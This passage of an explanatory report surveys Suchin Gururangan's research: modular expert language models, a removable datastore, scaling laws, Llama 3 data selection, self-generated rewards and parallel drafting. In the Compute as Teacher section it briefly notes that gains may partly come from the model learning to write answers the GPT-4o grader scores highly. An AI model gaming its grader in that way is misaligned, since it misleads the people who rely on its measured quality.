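A small *T* concentrates the weight on the nearest experts, and a value of 0.1 worked well in most settings. The system can also use only the nearest few experts. Unlike Branch-Train-Merge, it does not need a sample of the target domain in advance.

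After training on 84 billion tokens of web text, a dense model had a perplexity of 13.82, and a collection of 32 experts had 13.01. Using only the four nearest experts for each prediction gave 13.05. The team tried up to 128 experts and up to 168 billion tokens. With 168 billion tokens, 16 experts worked best, because adding more left each one with too little training text. Experts trained on random groups of text again did worse than a dense model.

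Sixteen experts of 1.3 billion parameters each, with four active at a time, matched the perplexity of a dense model with 6.7 billion parameters while using 3.5 times less training computation. This was the largest saving, but the estimate includes the computation used to train the original OPT models, so a different starting point could change it.

The results on tasks were less consistent. On six classification tasks, with eight worked examples in each prompt, the collection of 16 experts averaged 69.9%, compared with 66.2% for the dense model of the same size as one expert. With only the nearest expert active, the collection averaged 65.4%, below the dense model, although it had better perplexity. Part of the problem was that an expert trained on similar text was not necessarily the best at answering questions about it. When the team instead weighted experts by their accuracy on the worked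 examples, the score with one active expert rose to 68.1%.

### SILO: a removable store of text

Removing an expert removes a whole domain, but an author may want to withdraw a single book. Sewon Min, Gururangan and colleagues designed a system for this in *SILO Language Models* (2023), to which Min and Gururangan contributed equally. They collected 228 billion tokens of public-domain and permissively licensed text, including court decisions, computer code and old books. They trained their main 1.3-billion-parameter model on the 99.6 billion tokens with the fewest restrictions. About 59% of this text was code, 27% was legal text and only 0.2% was news.

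Text with higher legal risk, such as recent books, news and private emails, goes into a separate datastore. For every token in it, the system stores a vector that represents the text before that token. When the model is about to make a prediction, the system finds the stored vectors most similar to the current text and checks which tokens followed them. It turns these tokens into a second set of probabilities and combines the two:

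λ · P(next token from the model) + (1 − λ) · P(next token from the datastore),

where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If an author objects, the operator can delete the relevant entries, and they will have no effect on later predictions. The system can also show which stored passages contributed to an answer.

The model's average perplexity was 19.0 on eight kinds of text, most of them absent from its training data. Adding the datastore lowered it to 12.0. Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on high-risk text, scored 11.3, so the datastore closed about 90% of the gap between the two models. The datastore also raised average accuracy on ten classification tasks from 57.0% to 71.1%, slightly above Pythia's 70.8%.

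The results behind the average perplexity varied widely by type of text. With the datastore, SILO did better than Pythia on news, with a perplexity of 8.0 against 12.0, but worse on Wikipedia (14.5 against 9.1) and on a collection of mostly copyrighted books (17.4 against 12.6). The comparison also favoured SILO, because its datastore held up to a billion tokens of the same kind of text as the test, while Pythia had no datastore. Pythia also improved when the team gave it one.

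The system still uses copyrighted text to generate new text, and Min and colleagues did not claim to have removed the legal risk. They argued only that attribution and deletion could strengthen a defence of fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. They also warned that books in the public domain in the United States may still be under copyright elsewhere.

### FlexOlmo: experts trained on private data

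Some organisations, such as hospitals and banks, cannot hand over their text even for a removable store. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lets them train an expert themselves and share only the trained expert. Smith, Zettlemoyer, Lewis, Margaret Li and Min co-wrote the paper, but Gururangan did not.

The team first trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Each data owner takes a copy and adds a second set of feedforward layers, called an expert. The owner trains the expert and a vector that represents it on its own text, while the rest of the model stays frozen. The team then puts all the experts into one model, where a router compares their vectors with each token to decide which experts should process it. Because every expert was trained alongside the same frozen public model, the experts can work together without joint training.

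This layout is closer to DEMix than to Branch-Train-Merge, because the experts are sets of feedforward layers that share the rest of the model. But the shared layers are never trained on the private text, so deleting an expert removes its owner's data from the model completely. This solves the problem that DEMix had with removal.

The team tested the design on seven collections of text, including news, code, mathematics and Reddit posts, as stand-ins for private data. The final model had 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion were active at a time. Branch-Train-Merge had done best in a preliminary test of earlier methods for combining experts, so the team used it as the main baseline.

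| Tasks | Public model | Branch-Train-Merge | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all categories | 42.4 | 47.6 | 52.4 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 23.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 24.0 | 17.2 |

A large part of FlexOlmo's lead comes from mathematics. Without that category, the averages would be 50.0 for Branch-Train-Merge and 52.8 for FlexOlmo. Branch-Train-Merge had a good mathematics expert, which scored 53.1 on its own. Its weakness was probably the way it weighted the experts, which depended on how well each one predicted the wording of the question. In the preliminary test, Branch-Train-Merge scored 21.2 on mathematics, compared with 41.5 when another language model chose one expert for each question. The same gap between predicting text and solving tasks had appeared in the clustering experiments.

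FlexOlmo, which kept the data separate, still scored lower than a model trained on all the same data together. In the preliminary test, with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 and the jointly trained model 51.5, though the latter used about twice the computation. With equal computation and half the data, the jointly trained model scored 46.3.

Sharing an expert can also reveal some of its training text. Shi and colleagues gave the model the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and tried to make it reproduce the rest. They succeeded, at least approximately, for 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% for a model not trained on the collection. For sensitive data, they recommended differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits what a model can reveal about any one example.

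### How the work continues

In his lecture, Zettlemoyer presents DEMix, Branch-Train-Merge and FlexOlmo as steps towards "A Decentralized Future", in which different groups develop parts of a model at their own pace. He notes that most modern models are already *mixtures of experts*, with many small feedforward networks and a router that selects a few for each token. However, developers use this design mainly to save computation, and they normally train all the parts together. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) had already combined separately trained models into a mixture of experts, but the result needed further joint training.

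At least one project outside the group has used the idea. Danish Foundation Models, which develops open models for Danish, has based its architecture on FlexOlmo, according to *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), a post by AI2. Research on dividing models into parts continues in *EMO* (2026), which is about mixtures of experts that become modular during pretraining, and in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026), both of which cite Branch-Train-Merge.

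In his lecture, Zettlemoyer raised the open question of how separate groups could share *post-training*, the later stage that shapes how a model answers. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) applies the FlexOlmo approach to this stage. According to a summary on the third-party website labindex, the combined model averaged 49.1 on 19 benchmarks, compared with 47.8 for ordinary post-training of a single model and 50.5 for full retraining. Owners can replace one expert without retraining the others.

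## What has he worked on at Meta and since?

Gururangan became a research scientist at Meta after finishing his PhD in 2024. He probably started between March 2024, when a paper listed his affiliation as the University of Washington, and February 2025, when *BTS* (Zhang, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) listed it as "GenAI at Meta", the company's generative AI group.

He already knew people at Meta, including Zettlemoyer and Lewis, and had worked with them on the experiments with separate experts while he was still a student. Lewis was in the same Meta group as Gururangan in 2025.

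### Predicting large models from small ones

The March 2024 paper, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024), is also from his time as a student. It is about *scaling laws*, formulas that use the results of small models to predict how good a large one will be. Developers use them because they cannot afford to try many recipes at full size.

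Most scaling laws assumed compute-optimal training, which gets the best model from a fixed amount of computation and uses roughly 20 tokens per parameter. But developers often train a smaller model on far more text because it is cheaper to run. The smallest Llama 2 model, for example, was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter. Most laws also predicted only the loss (the logarithm of perplexity), while people usually choose models by their scores on tasks.

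The team trained 104 models on three public corpora. The models had between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters and between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter. The team predicted the loss, L, with the formula

L = E + (a · M^η + b · M^(−η)) · C^(−η),

where C is the amount of training computation, M is the number of tokens per parameter and E is the lowest loss that any model could reach. The experiments supply a, b and η. Since M affects only the part in brackets, models with extra training text should improve at the same rate as compute-optimal ones when computation grows, just from a different starting point. A second formula converts the loss into an average error rate on tasks:

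error = ε − k · exp(−γL).

The team used five small models to predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens. The prediction was within 0.7% of the true value, and the small models took 300 times less computation than the larger one. They also predicted the average error rate of a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 17 tasks to within 0.05% of its value, using 20 times less computation.

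The second result is less robust than it looks. On the other two corpora, the same prediction was off by 0.14% and 2.94%. Without the largest of the models used to fit the formula, the error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. Predictions for single tasks were much worse, with errors of 26% to 82% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage. A small model already did clearly better than chance on all 17 tasks, so the study gives less guidance on abilities that appear only in larger models.

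### Llama 3

Gururangan is one of many co-authors on *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's paper about a family of openly available models. The paper appeared in July 2024, so he may have started contributing before he graduated. The author list doesn't show which decisions or experiments were his.

The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, compared with 1.8 trillion for Llama 2. It is a dense model, the kind that Gururangan criticised in his dissertation the same year. Meta chose this design over a mixture of experts because it wanted training to be as stable as possible.

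To select web pages, Meta experimented with several quality filters. One used fastText to recognise pages that Wikipedia might cite. For another, the team wrote down what they meant by quality, had Llama 2 judge a set of documents against the description, and trained a smaller model to imitate its judgements. Meta then chose the mix of text in stages:

1. A classifier sorted web pages by the kind of information they contained, and the team reduced categories that are over-represented on the web, such as arts and entertainment.
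2. They trained several small models on a candidate mix and used a scaling law to predict how a large model would do on it.
3. After repeating this for other mixes, they trained a larger model on the most promising one and tested it on benchmarks.

The final mix was about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. To judge a small specialised dataset with less compute, the team took a half-trained model with 8 billion parameters and trained it on 40 billion more tokens, 30% of them from the new dataset, while lowering the learning rate to zero.

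Meta also trained its smaller models for much longer than is compute-optimal. It trained the 8-billion-parameter model on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, which is about three times the highest ratio that Gadre and colleagues had tested.

### Branch-Train-Stitch: connecting frozen experts

At Meta, Gururangan also returned to the subject of his dissertation. He was a joint last author, with Lewis and Emily Dinan, of *BTS* (Branch-Train-Stitch). Branch-Train-Merge had combined experts only by averaging their predictions, so one expert could not use another's intermediate results. Branch-Train-Stitch connects the experts with small trainable *stitch layers* and leaves the experts unchanged.

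Zhang and colleagues started with a seed model of 2.7 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3's text mix. They made three copies and trained each on 200 billion more tokens, one on code, one on mathematics and one on text in many languages. They then used the seed as a hub connected to all three experts, which have no direct connections to each other.

Each model has 20 layers, and the team put a stitch layer after every fifth one. As a model processes a token, every layer produces a vector, called a hidden state, that represents the token in its context. The first kind of stitch layer passes information from the experts to the hub:

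new h₀ = g₀ · h₀ + Σᵢ gᵢ · Wᵢhᵢ.

Here h₀ is the hub's hidden state and hᵢ is the state of expert i. The matrix Wᵢ translates the expert's state into a form that the hub can use. The weights g add up to 1, and the layer calculates them from the hub's state, so they can change with every token. The second kind of stitch layer passes information back to each expert:

new hᵢ = (1 − gᵢ) · hᵢ + gᵢ · Wᵢh₀.

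In this case each gᵢ is a separate number between 0 and 1, and Wᵢ translates in the other direction. The two kinds alternate, and the hub produces the final prediction. The team trained only the stitch layers, on 15 billion tokens.

They compared the result with several other ways of combining the same four models. One of these, BAM, combines them into a mixture of experts and then trains the whole model. The table gives scores on eight tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

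| Model | All eight tests | MMLU | GSM8K | Other six tests | Parameters trained to combine the models | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed alone | 24.0 | 28.4 | 10.5 | 25.6 | none | 2.7 billion |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 26.9 | 30.6 | 12.7 | 28.6 | none | 10.8 billion |
| BAM | 27.8 | 35.2 | 20.3 | 27.8 | 8.4 billion | 8.4 billion |
| Branch-Train-Stitch | 28.1 | 35.8 | 20.2 | 28.1 | 264 million | 11 billion |

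Branch-Train-Stitch had the best average, but its lead over Branch-Train-Merge comes entirely from MMLU and GSM8K. Branch-Train-Merge was slightly ahead on the other six tests. Branch-Train-Stitch did about as well as BAM while training only 3% as many parameters.

The team also tested whether the connections could produce an ability that no expert had. They joined the mathematics expert to a new Russian expert and trained the stitch layers on 2 billion tokens of Russian mathematics. On school problems in Russian, the combined model scored 16.0%, compared with 10.8% for the mathematics expert alone and 9.6% for the Russian expert. The seed model reached 14.0% after training on the same Russian mathematics, so much of the gain came from the extra text. On the English problems, the combined model scored 13.3%, below the mathematics expert's 20.5%.

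The design has two drawbacks as a way for separate groups to share work. Every model has to run for every token, which takes about four times as much computation as running the seed. Someone also has to train the stitch layers on text from each expert's domain, and retrain them when an expert is added or removed. Branch-Train-Merge needs no such training, and FlexOlmo later combined experts without access to their owners' private text.

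### Compute as Teacher: learning without an answer key

Gururangan's other papers from Meta are mostly about post-training. He helped develop Critic-RM, a *reward model*, which scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. Critic-RM also writes a critique of each answer. According to *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), critiques of this kind mainly serve to improve the scoring and give little practical advice on fixing the answer. He also worked on using sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a model's internal states into simpler features, to choose varied examples for fine-tuning.

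A more ambitious project dealt with tasks that have no answer key. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat the attempts that earned high rewards. This works well in mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but health advice has no single correct answer to check against. In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2025) had the model produce its own reference answer:

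1. The model that is learning answers the same question eight times.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the eight answers, but not the question, and combines them into one reference answer. Hiding the question discourages the copy from simply making a ninth attempt.
3. In mathematics, an attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not.
4. For health advice, the frozen copy turns the reference into a list of yes-or-no criteria. OpenAI's GPT-4o checks each attempt against the list, and the reward is the share of criteria that the attempt meets.

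The training method then compares the attempts with each other by subtracting the group's average reward from each reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation. If three of eight mathematics answers match the reference, the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each matching answer scores about 1.3 and each of the others about −0.8, so training makes answers like the matching ones more likely.

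Jayalath and colleagues tested this on three small models, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Scores rose by up to 33% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and by up to 30% on HealthBench, a test of health conversations. Both figures are relative to the original model's score. On HealthBench, training with the model's own criteria worked about as well as training with criteria written by doctors for two of the three models. It worked better than asking GPT-4o whether an attempt matched the reference as a whole.

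On about 1% of the mathematics problems, the reference, which combines the attempts, was correct although all eight attempts were wrong, so picking the best attempt would have failed. With Qwen, the combined answers were right 85% of the time, compared with 81% for taking the most common answer. Given only one attempt, the frozen copy reached 80%, so it was using information from several attempts when it combined them.

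For MATH-500, the team trained and tested the model on the same 500 problems. Training did not use the correct answers, but the result does not show how much the model would improve on new problems. The HealthBench test was better designed, with 500 conversations held back from training, but GPT-4o graded the answers in both training and testing. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o scores highly. Progress also stops once the attempts become too similar, because the frozen copy then has few differences to resolve. If all the attempts share a mistake, the reference will probably contain it too.

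### Reasoning in several short drafts

*Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, by Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025), also combines several attempts, but mainly to answer a question faster. Reasoning models usually write a long chain of thought before they answer. A longer chain tends to help, but it takes more time and fills the model's *context*, the text it can take into account at once. The paper proposes Parallel-Distill-Refine, in which the model writes several drafts at the same time, condenses them into short notes and starts the next round from the notes alone. The last round produces a single answer.

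The team tested the method on problems from AIME, a difficult US school mathematics competition. They counted only the tokens that must be generated one after another, as a rough measure of waiting time. With about 49,000 such tokens, OpenAI's o3-mini solved 76.9% of the 2024 problems using a long chain of thought, 81.5% by repeatedly revising a single answer, and 86.7% using Parallel-Distill-Refine.

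Parallel-Distill-Refine saves time but not necessarily computation. In one test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 90.6%, while revising a single answer 17 times scored 90.4%. Both used 442,000 tokens in total, but Parallel-Distill-Refine had to generate only 172,000 of them in sequence.

It also depends on how well the model recognises its own mistakes. When Madaan and colleagues passed on only incorrect drafts, accuracy fell sharply, and more for o3-mini than for Gemini.

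Reinforcement learning on the same draft-and-condense procedure helped a model with 8 billion parameters. Using the procedure, the model scored 79.2% on the 2024 problems, compared with 75.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 67.5% on the 2025 problems, compared with 65.8%. These gains are small, equal to about one problem out of 30 in 2024 and half a problem out of 30 in 2025. Applying the new training after the ordinary kind gave 80.8% and 70.4%, though some of that improvement may come from training for longer.

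### The move to Anthropic

Gururangan had left Meta by the time these last two papers appeared, in September and October 2025. Both list his affiliation as Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, with a note that he did the work at Meta. The May 2026 revision of *Compute as Teacher* still lists him at Anthropic. Listings that place him at Meta refer to his first job after the PhD. Neither paper gives his role at Anthropic or describes any research he has done there.
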